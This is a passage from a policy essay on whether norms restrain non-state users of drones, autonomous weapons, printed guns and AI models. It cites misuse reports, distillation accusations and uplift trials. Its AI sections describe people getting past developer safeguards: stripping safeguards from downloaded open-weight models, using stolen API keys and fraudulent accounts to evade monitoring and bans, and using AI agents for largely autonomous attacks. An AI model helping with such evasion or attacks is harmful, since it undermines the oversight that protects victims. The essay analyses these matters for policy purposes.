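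The best count of these groups comes from *What's driving conflict today* (2025) by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world. It found that 469 non-state armed groups had used drones in an attack in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. They include insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, and they operated drones in at least 17 countries during 2025.

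The number of groups that have used drones is a poor guide to the amount of violence, because a village militia that used one drone once counts as much as a movement with an arsenal. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state actors take place in the Middle East and North Africa. Hamas is based there, as are the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen. Insurgents across Africa carried out nearly 60 drone attacks in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before, according to ADF Magazine, which is published by the US military's Africa Command. Two groups active in Mali were behind more than half of them. By contrast, Islamic State's West African branch had made only ten drone attacks since 2014, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose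 sharply last year* (2026).

Drone attacks can spread very quickly once they begin. The Guardian reports that attacks in Colombia rose from 38 in 2024 to 149 in 2025 by one count, and from 61 to 333 by the defence ministry's. They nearly quadrupled by the first count and more than quintupled by the second. The number of municipalities affected grew from 12 to 41.

These users are numerous and private, but many of them are not anonymous. ELN and FARC fighters claimed all seven drone attacks recorded against Colombian police and army units in January 2026. The sceptic's third premise, that anonymous actors are seldom punished for a breach, therefore does little to explain their conduct. The government knew whom to blame, but it was already fighting them and had few further penalties to threaten.

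### A missile regime built for heavier weapons

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which is not a treaty, is the main international arrangement on the spread of missiles and drones. Seven large industrial democracies founded it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. *The Paradox of Precision* (Lifshitz and Meents, 2020) explains that members agree to restrict their exports, especially of systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometres.

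The founders chose these thresholds with nuclear weapons in mind. Half a tonne was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres was about the distance a missile would have to travel in the smaller regions where they feared a nuclear war. Neither threshold depends on accuracy. An accurate drone needs far less explosive than a rocket that only lands near its target, and the drone's operator may be only a few kilometres from the target.

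The regime also has looser controls for drones that fly 300 kilometres with a lighter load, but each member decides for itself whether to approve such sales. Iran is not a member, so the controls do not apply to the long-range drones it has supplied to the Houthis. The regime covers almost no hobby drones.

Members could lower the thresholds, but the list would then cover machines that farmers, surveyors and film crews buy in very large numbers. Vaynman and Volpe put drones in their dead zone from 2006 onward because of this difficulty. In 2020 the United States instead began to apply the regime less strictly to large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, partly because American manufacturers were losing sales to China.

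### A norm about the recipient

Lifshitz and Meents, both officers in the Israel Defense Forces, wanted to close this gap with a norm based on who receives a weapon instead of its range. States would agree not to supply any non-state actor with precision weapons that strike from a distance. The ban would cover rockets, missiles and drones, together with certain components, manufacturing capacity and know-how.

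The UN Security Council set a precedent in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to refrain from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass laws against the spread of these weapons. Lifshitz and Meents would prefer another Security Council resolution, because it would bind all states, but would accept an initiative by a group of willing governments. The Arms Trade Treaty already forbids exports that a government knows will be used to commit grave war crimes, but it binds only its members and has no provisions for verification or punishment.

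Most harm from small drones is cumulative, so a norm that stopped half of the transfers would be well worth having. But a precise hit on a chemical plant comes closer to single-breach harm, because a single transfer could be enough to cause it. In February 2016 Hassan Nasrallah, then the leader of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, said that a missile on the ammonia plants in Haifa would equal an atomic bomb, though he was making a threat and had reason to exaggerate.

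The proposal's two advocates admit its weaknesses. Civilian and military versions of the technology overlap, companies would resist losing sales, and governments disagree about which groups deserve weapons. Western governments relied on the Syrian Democratic Forces in the war against Islamic State, for example, while Russia saw that force very differently. States proposing a ban would have to either stop arming their own partners or exempt them, and an exemption would give every supplier an excuse, because every supplier regards the group it arms as a partner.

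### When the supplier is a government

Sudan tests such a norm in a case where states are the likely suppliers. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have fought the Sudanese army since 2023. *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (The Independent, 2026) reports that ACLED traces the army's drone technology to Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and the RSF's to networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates deny arming the RSF. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, about seven times as many as in 2024. The number of drone attacks rose by only 81 per cent, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people. These figures combine both sides' attacks, so they do not show how much of the increase the RSF caused.

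Explicit rules already covered part of this supply. The Security Council banned arms transfers to non-governmental forces in Darfur, the RSF's home region, in 2004. It forbade unauthorised deliveries to Lebanon in 2006 and deliveries to the Houthis in 2015. Yet Lifshitz and Meents use Hezbollah and the Houthis as two of their main examples when arguing that a norm is missing. Rules existed in these places, but governments were unwilling to enforce them. Lifshitz and Meents nearly concede this when they observe that the success of arms embargoes has varied with the will of other states.

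The embargoes have had some effect. Accused suppliers deny the transfers, much as Syria denied using gas, which suggests that supplying weapons openly would hurt them. Governments have also cited the embargo on the Houthis when their navies seized cargoes of Iranian weapons. A general norm could extend these modest effects to conflicts on which the Security Council has never acted. It would govern actors that others can identify and pressure by threatening their trade and alliances.

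### When the supplier is a rebel group or a shop

In early 2026 the Somali insurgent group al-Shabaab received large shipments of weapons, including drones, from the Houthis, another non-state group, according to ACLED researchers cited by ADF Magazine. A rule for governments affects such a deal only indirectly, by reducing what governments give the Houthis, and it becomes less effective as the Houthis learn to build more of their own equipment.

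In Myanmar, many of the groups fighting the military government have managed without a foreign sponsor. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones there to commercial components, freely available knowledge, loose networks that share it, and improvised production. This supply chain doesn't need a government, and the people in it don't even have to know that they are helping to make a weapon.

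The proposed norm can do little here. If it forbids only sales to people the seller knows will misuse the parts, it doesn't cover an online shop that sells a motor or a camera to a stranger. If it also forbids unknowing sales, every such shop has to investigate its customers, nearly all of whom are hobbyists. Stopping people from sharing know-how is even harder, since it would mean policing conversations.

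The transfer norm fits best where an armed group receives many large, state-made drones. It may also save the most lives there, if the Sudanese figures reflect heavier weapons and not just more crowded targets. The norm is least suited to the cases closest to the sceptic's argument, where private individuals assemble a weapon from things anyone can legally buy.

### A commercial chip in Zaporizhzhia

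A strike in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026 showed that even an advanced weapon can use ordinary parts. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Russian drone that looked like a small model aeroplane. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Investigators found that it had flown without any link to a human operator, steering itself with a commercially available chip made by the American company Nvidia.

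The United States has restricted chip exports to Russia since 2022, but a chip still reached the drone. Such chips are small and, unlike enriched uranium, sell in large numbers and have many peaceful uses, so a supplier can't easily tell which buyer will put them in a weapon.

Although the drone was made from ordinary parts, its guidance software was experimental and backed by a state at war. Private groups could copy the software more easily than they could have written it, but the strike is not evidence that any of them has done so.

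Autonomy can make an attack harder to attribute. A remotely piloted drone exchanges radio signals with its operator, and investigators or soldiers can trace these to find the operator. A drone that flies autonomously gives off no such signals. Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees a further legal problem even when the launcher is known, because international criminal law requires intent and the operators chose a category of target, not the people who died. The same article recounts an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten autonomous Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers.

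### What governments decided in Geneva

By September 2026, diplomats had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus. On 4 September, the convention's expert group adopted a report containing elements of a possible agreement. The member states met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with it.

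Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding treaty, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing laws of war were enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. The members settled on "elaborate" instead. According to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow under regulation.

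The expert group now has a mandate to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. Governments put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any of the 128 members can still block the result.

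### Would the Geneva rules reach private users?

The fullest public draft of rules on autonomous weapons, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), has three provisions that bear on non-state users. The first restates that the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, and that all of these remain accountable for their decisions about autonomous weapons. The second bars states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The third requires states to take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction. Nearly all the other provisions, such as those on testing, training and a responsible chain of command, are instructions to governments about their own forces.

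The group weakened this in its final week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, records that the chair removed a paragraph because some delegations thought its "shall" sounded too much like a treaty. Austria regretted losing the passage on "manufacturing and other issues". This was apparently the paragraph that limited transfers, since Armenia then complained that the revised text did not deal with transfer or the risk of diversion. The deleted rule would have covered only weapons that can never be used lawfully, but it was the part of the draft closest to the norm Lifshitz and Meents wanted.

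The next day Turkey, a major drone exporter, said that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations and should not become a step towards a binding treaty, according to the United Nations. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia told a later preparatory meeting it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions.

Another decision could matter more for home-made weapons. The chair put on record that a system counts as an autonomous weapon because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A model aeroplane with a commercial chip could therefore fall within the definition if it can find and attack a target by itself.

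If the instrument became a binding protocol, it might also bind rebels. Since 2001 governments have been able to accept an amendment that applies the convention's rules to every party to a civil war on their territory. Such rules would cover a drug cartel only if its fighting with the state were intense enough to count as an armed conflict, and they would not cover a lone attacker in peacetime. The norm would apply to lone attackers, and to cartels below that threshold, only if a state wrote it into its criminal law.

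The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) took the danger from private users more seriously than the draft did. It warned that armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, and that criminals or terrorists might use them. The ICRC therefore asked governments to prohibit developing or using any autonomous weapon triggered by the presence of a person, and to allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Such a ban could reduce private use even if no private user obeyed it. If armies never order these weapons, factories do not mass-produce them, and there are fewer to steal, buy or copy. This argument is stronger for complete weapons than for software and commercial chips, which would exist anyway.

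### The Liberator and its successors

Printed guns spread as digital files. In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the design of the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of plastic. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times within about two days. The US State Department then told Wilson's group, Defense Distributed, to remove it, because posting a weapon design online might amount to exporting it without a licence. The group complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

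Wilson fits Finnemore and Sikkink's description of a norm entrepreneur, except that he campaigned against restraint. He believed everyone should be able to have a gun and governments should be unable to prevent it.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the files were speech protected by the American constitution. In 2018 the Trump administration settled the case and agreed to let the group publish. Several states objected, and a federal judge in Seattle suspended the permission the day before it was due to take effect. In 2020 the government moved responsibility for most such files to the Commerce Department, whose rules require a licence for posting ready-to-print gun files on the open internet. An appeals court allowed the change in 2021. Throughout the six years of litigation, anyone who looked for the files could find them.

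Later designers, many using pseudonyms, produced sturdier weapons. In 2020, a German designer released a semi-automatic gun for people living under strict gun laws. Police identified him and raided his home in 2021, and he died shortly afterwards. Identifying him did not slow the gun's spread. Others kept sharing and improving the design, which turned up in police seizures in several countries and among resistance fighters in Myanmar.

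American police are recovering more printed guns, though from a low base. The campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety collected data from twenty police departments, which had recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. Twenty departments are a small sample, and officers have become better at recognising printed parts. According to the federal firearms agency, police across the country recovered and traced 27,490 privately made guns of all kinds in 2023, up from 1,629 in 2017. Most of these were built from kits of factory-made parts rather than printed, and privately made guns were a small share of the several hundred thousand guns that American police trace each year.

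The government could regulate the kits because they have sellers. A 2022 federal rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in March 2025, requires serial numbers and background checks for many kits. Recoveries of home-made guns fell in several large cities after the rule took effect. Some makers may since have switched from kits to printers, which would explain why the two trends differ, but there is too little data to establish this.

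Other countries have made the file itself illegal. New South Wales in Australia has punished possession of digital gun blueprints with up to 14 years in prison since 2015. Singapore passed a similar law in 2021, and in 2023 Canada made it a crime to possess or share such files in order to make or traffic guns. Police cannot search every hard drive, so these laws mostly add a charge against suspects whom police found for another reason. The laws may still deter people who are only curious, who probably made up most of the Liberator's first 100,000 downloaders.

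### What kept use down

Far more people have had access to a drone or the files for printing a gun than have used either to attack anyone. Most of them surely never wanted to. For those who might have attacked, the evidence points to several obstacles, few of which were norms they had accepted.

The main limits on the use of printed guns have been the skill they require and their poor reliability, and disapproval of the weapon played no part in the following cases. The Liberator seems to have been used in hardly any serious crimes, and a buyer in Texas could easily get a better gun. In October 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in the German city of Halle with home-made guns, some of which had printed parts. He wanted to prove that such weapons worked, but they jammed repeatedly. A locked door kept him out of the synagogue, though he killed two people nearby. In Myanmar, several resistance groups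 told the BBC in 2025 that they had stopped using printed guns, partly because they had obtained conventional ones.

Ammunition and explosives are harder to make at home than plastic parts, and most governments license the people who sell them. These controls restrain buyers whether or not they agree with them. When Japanese police arrested a man in 2014 for printing several guns, they found no ammunition. The controls do rest on a norm, but it is the suppliers who have internalised it. Governments and dealers widely accept that explosives should not go to strangers.

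Policing works partly because attackers often need help. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a man in Nashville who planned to fly a drone carrying explosives into an electricity substation. The people he took for accomplices were undercover FBI employees. Such policing is coercion in Hurd's sense, but it also depends on the fact that most people would report such a plan or refuse to join it.

Mexican cartels have used armed drones in Mexico for years, but by the end of 2025 they had carried out few if any such attacks in the United States, where they also operate and anyone can buy the same drones. Their members presumably hold the same beliefs in both countries, so the difference is more likely due to stronger American policing and the risk that violence would disturb a profitable market. Some ransomware gangs similarly avoid attacking Russia.

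There is little evidence that moral belief restrains armed groups. The Guardian reports that most drone attacks in Colombia have targeted police, soldiers and rival groups. This could reflect some respect for civilians, but it could equally reflect whom the groups are fighting. ACLED attributes about two thirds of all violence against civilians worldwide in 2025 to non-state armed groups and mobs, so a general reluctance to harm civilians is not a promising explanation.

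Belief in a norm probably has its greatest effect on people who never appear in these figures. Japan has some of the world's strictest gun laws, a public with little wish to own guns, and very few shootings. Yet in July 2022 a man killed Shinzo Abe, the former prime minister, using ammunition he had made himself and a gun he had built by hand without a printer.

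## AI models: costly to build, cheap to copy

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, whereas a second atomic bomb requires more uranium or plutonium and a second printed gun requires more plastic. Building a leading model, however, is a large industrial project that few companies can afford, and outsiders can see it much as they can see a uranium plant. If the company then publishes the model, strangers can copy it as freely as hackers copy a program. AI therefore resembles nuclear weapons while a model is being built and hacking tools once it is published, so the prospects for a norm depend on the stage at which it applies.

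### The life of a model

The Chinese company Z.ai released the AI model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Like other models of its kind, it consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts by training the model on text and other data.

Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI. Epoch AI found that the American developer Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for running models for customers. Epoch AI also tracks large AI data centres through satellite images and permits. At the training stage, a government can identify the developer and stop the work by withholding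 chips, electricity or permission. But it can't tell from a satellite image what the chips are computing, which is one reason Vaynman and Volpe expect treaties on AI to be difficult.

The developer then decides how to release the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models and sell access to the models over the internet. This lets them monitor requests, refuse some, close accounts and withdraw a model altogether. They can sometimes identify users. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced attacks on about fifty organisations to two people it described as undergraduates in Hunan, China. But users can hide behind other people's accounts. One politically motivated hacker attacked several victims using stolen API keys, which let a program use a customer's account, according to Anthropic's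 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

Z.ai instead made GLM-5.2 an open-weight model, which means that anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run them. This has real advantages. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own needs, and rely on it without fearing that the developer will change or discontinue it. But a developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up its power to monitor users, ban them or recall the model, as Britain's AI Security Institute points out in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

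A government could still order websites that distribute the weights to take them down. That would stop some new downloads but, as with the files for the Liberator pistol, would not delete the copies people already have. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can also remove its safeguards. No company sees what they ask it to do, and investigators have to wait for an attack and then try to trace it.

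A case in Mali shows how little an account ban achieves at this point. Anthropic found that a single subscriber had used its model Claude to build a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards, and judged that he was a consultant working with the state intelligence service. Anthropic closed the account, but the finished system kept running because it used other models on local computers.

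### How far open models trail

Publishing models would matter less if the ones people can download were years behind the best. Researchers measure the lag by finding the latest closed model (one whose weights are private) that an open model can match, then comparing their release dates. Several have done this for GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026), an American government body that tests AI models, assessed the model's general ability and hacking skill. AISI tested only hacking, using short tasks and long simulated attacks on whole networks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a public index that combines about ten tests of general ability.

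| What the test measured | Tester | Closed model with similar results | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| General ability | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Hacking | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The lag for the same model thus varies by a factor of two. Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as a single distance hides which abilities open models have acquired.

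The average gap also depends on how it is measured. From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of many tests. The lag was six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one to count as having caught up. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI finds that the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private and companies do not always release their most capable models.

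There is no clear sign that the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI found that open models' lag in hacking ability had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. In October 2026, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. AISI also cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that the closed models Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, had made in April. The full CAISI assessment rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

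A model that is months behind the leading models can still do damage. Epoch AI's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

### What a private person can run

Running a downloaded model requires suitable hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than 2,500 dollars could run open models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Epoch said the real lag was probably somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

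The largest open models need far more memory. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). Even if each parameter takes up only half a byte, the model fills 1,400 gigabytes, while the gaming card holds only 32. Running it in memory would take 44 such cards, which would cost about $110,000, not counting the rest of the equipment. Few individuals could afford that, though a criminal gang could.

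Smaller models keep improving, though. Ahmad Osman, a speaker at a 2026 industry conference, predicted that a single gaming graphics card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called the estimate conservative (AI Engineer (2026)). If he is right, abilities that closed models had in December 2025 will have taken about two years to reach an ordinary desktop computer, rather longer than Epoch AI's earlier measurement suggests.

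People can also rent computers or pay a company to run an open model for them. AISI estimated from advertised prices that one long simulated attack cost about 46 dollars with GLM-5.2, 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, and 85 dollars with the Claude models. Hardware costs still push some users towards companies that might be able to identify them from payment records.

### Distillation and the accusations of September 2026

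Developers can copy some of a model's abilities even when its weights are private. In distillation, a developer puts questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" on the answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The student's developer pays for a hard answer once and can then reuse it. Distillation can't transfer everything the teacher can do or remove the need for advanced chips. It is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

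On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. The companies had allegedly sent millions of requests since late 2024, partly through a grey market of resellers that hid where the requests came from. The agencies advised American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

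Anthropic published its own accusations two days later. It attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and said that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so volume alone would not distinguish these accounts from those of ordinary customers.

The agencies' account has at least one error, in either its dates or its list of models. It says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. This error does not refute the main accusation. Anthropic's records support that accusation in part, though Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

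A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but it defended distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complain in the state-run Global Times that the agencies offered no evidence. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

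The two governments had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up so far. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

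The main obstacle to a norm against distillation is the lack of agreement that it is wrong, rather than anonymity. American officials can name the companies involved and complain to their government. But China's commerce ministry openly defends distillation, whereas Syria denied using gas because it could not defend doing so. The American companies' terms of use are private contracts, and neither government has accepted them as an international standard.

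### What individuals have gained so far

Developers that host their models publish reports on misuse. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described an AI bot for romance scams, an online shop for stolen card data, and services that created false identities. The harm from such scams accumulates.

By September 2026 Anthropic was describing much larger operations by individuals and small groups. In November 2025 it had reported a suspected state campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely on its own. Less than a year later it found every class of attacker it investigated working this way, including criminals and lone activists. One criminal broke into a software provider and used AI agents for nearly all the work of extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic concludes that such attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers.

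An earlier Anthropic study covered 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the account holders used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic also found attackers using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. The most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI to carry out a whole operation, rather than for their technical skill.

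Misuse has also spread to conventional weapons. The September report covers six cases of people using Claude to write weapons software, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In Russia, freelance developers used it to work on a swarm of autonomous attack drones. In Yemen, a cell used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance and control code, and test-fired a rocket that apparently failed. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, said that models had become better over the previous year at optimising software for drones and missiles (Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026)). But the freelancers apparently already knew how to program, and a swarm needs airframes and explosives as well as code.

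These reports show what people tried to do, but not how much less they would have achieved without AI. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable, and the 832 accounts because it had enough detail about them. It cannot see what people do with open models on their own computers. Anthropic found that most of the influence campaigns it caught had attracted little or no genuine attention.

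Controlled trials can measure the difference AI makes by comparing a group that has access to it with a group that has only the internet. The best-known trials concern biology. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Participants with access to GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

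Anthropic tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, in 2025. Participants who used it to write plans scored 63 per cent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 per cent. The groups were very small, and a good score on a written plan doesn't mean its author could carry it out. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Opus 4 had been well below the level at which it could meaningfully help someone develop a biological weapon.

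*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) made the comparison in a laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted practical tasks, either with AI models or with the internet alone. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. A later statistical analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

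Together the trials suggest that models helped much more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. That fits Montgomery's argument that people learn practical skills by practising them. It may also explain why the hacking cases look more serious, since an attacker's finished product is code, which a model can write and run itself. The laboratory result becomes a less reliable guide with each new generation of models. The novices used models from mid-2025, and by mid-2026 the best open models had outscored those models on general tests.

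Anthropic's September report also includes five cases of possible biological misuse. They involved working scientists rather than novices, and Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. A norm against helping to make biological weapons is hard to apply in such cases, because even the company that can read the requests may not know what they are for.

### Are chips the new uranium?

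*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss possible AI counterparts to uranium and plutonium, something every developer needs and governments can withhold. Advanced chips are the usual candidate.

The case for controlling chips rests on how few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the design of the most advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates their production and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Under "Chips for Peace", a proposal that Hatz discusses, a group of countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly deny chips to countries that stayed outside. Like the non-proliferation treaty, the proposal offers access to the technology's benefits in return for restraint. Other supporters of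 chip controls also want developers to guard their models' weights, because withholding chips from a rival does little good if the rival can steal the finished model.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China despite export controls. Chinese companies may learn to make equivalents, and the controls give them more reason to try. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and people can copy a finished model without limit because it is software. The commentary adds that even one old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. A slightly outdated model that anyone can download may therefore be good enough for most purposes, legal or criminal.

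Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025 and scoring 150 on its index, took roughly 6.6 × 10^25 calculations to train. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released the following January, scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24, about one-eleventh as many. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the ratio is rough, but an advantage in chips doesn't keep others from reaching the same level of ability for long.

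The comparison also supports the other side if the American accusations are right. Moonshot is one of the companies accused of distillation, and a student model may be cheap to train partly because someone else paid to train an expensive teacher model. American agencies call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading for this reason. If so, a chip shortage would slow the most advanced developers directly and their imitators indirectly.

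Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models by controlling chips, but they think it is next to impossible to stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. They would therefore focus on how AI is used, for example by having the United States and China agree to limit its use in influence operations, much as the two countries agreed in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They would also hold countries responsible for what their companies do, as the Outer Space Treaty does.

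This seems right about the stages, and it shows where the analogy fails. Inspectors can keep counting uranium for as long as a country wants more bombs, because every bomb uses some up. Chips constrain a model's training once, and after that they limit only how many copies people can run at the same time. That limit still matters for cumulative harm, since a gang with one graphics card can't attack as many victims as a gang with a data centre. It matters less for single-breach harm, where one copy held by someone malicious may be enough. Governments' agreements on conduct also don't bind a private person who has a copy.

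Nuclear history also suggests that countries may resist controls they think favor a rival. Hatz recounts that the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The non-proliferation treaty came later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. China's commerce ministry now similarly accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and in November 2026 the United States announced further limits on chip sales to China. These limits may slow Chinese developers, but they are coercive and have not led to a norm that both countries accept.

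### Whom the norms of 2026 bind

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explains that "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These are large, identifiable companies with reputations and government contracts to protect, so the government can press them even without a law. But the group includes none of the six Chinese companies accused of distillation, among them the makers of the leading open-weight models. An earlier White House arrangement for reviewing the hacking ability of certain closed models reportedly did not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight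 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

Britain's proposal is aimed at governments. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham says he wants to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Because China and the United States both belong to the G20, the compact could reach the governments of nearly all the leading developers, which the White House accord does not. It is still only a proposal, and even if every member accepted it, it would affect private users only through what governments then required of companies and wrote into law.

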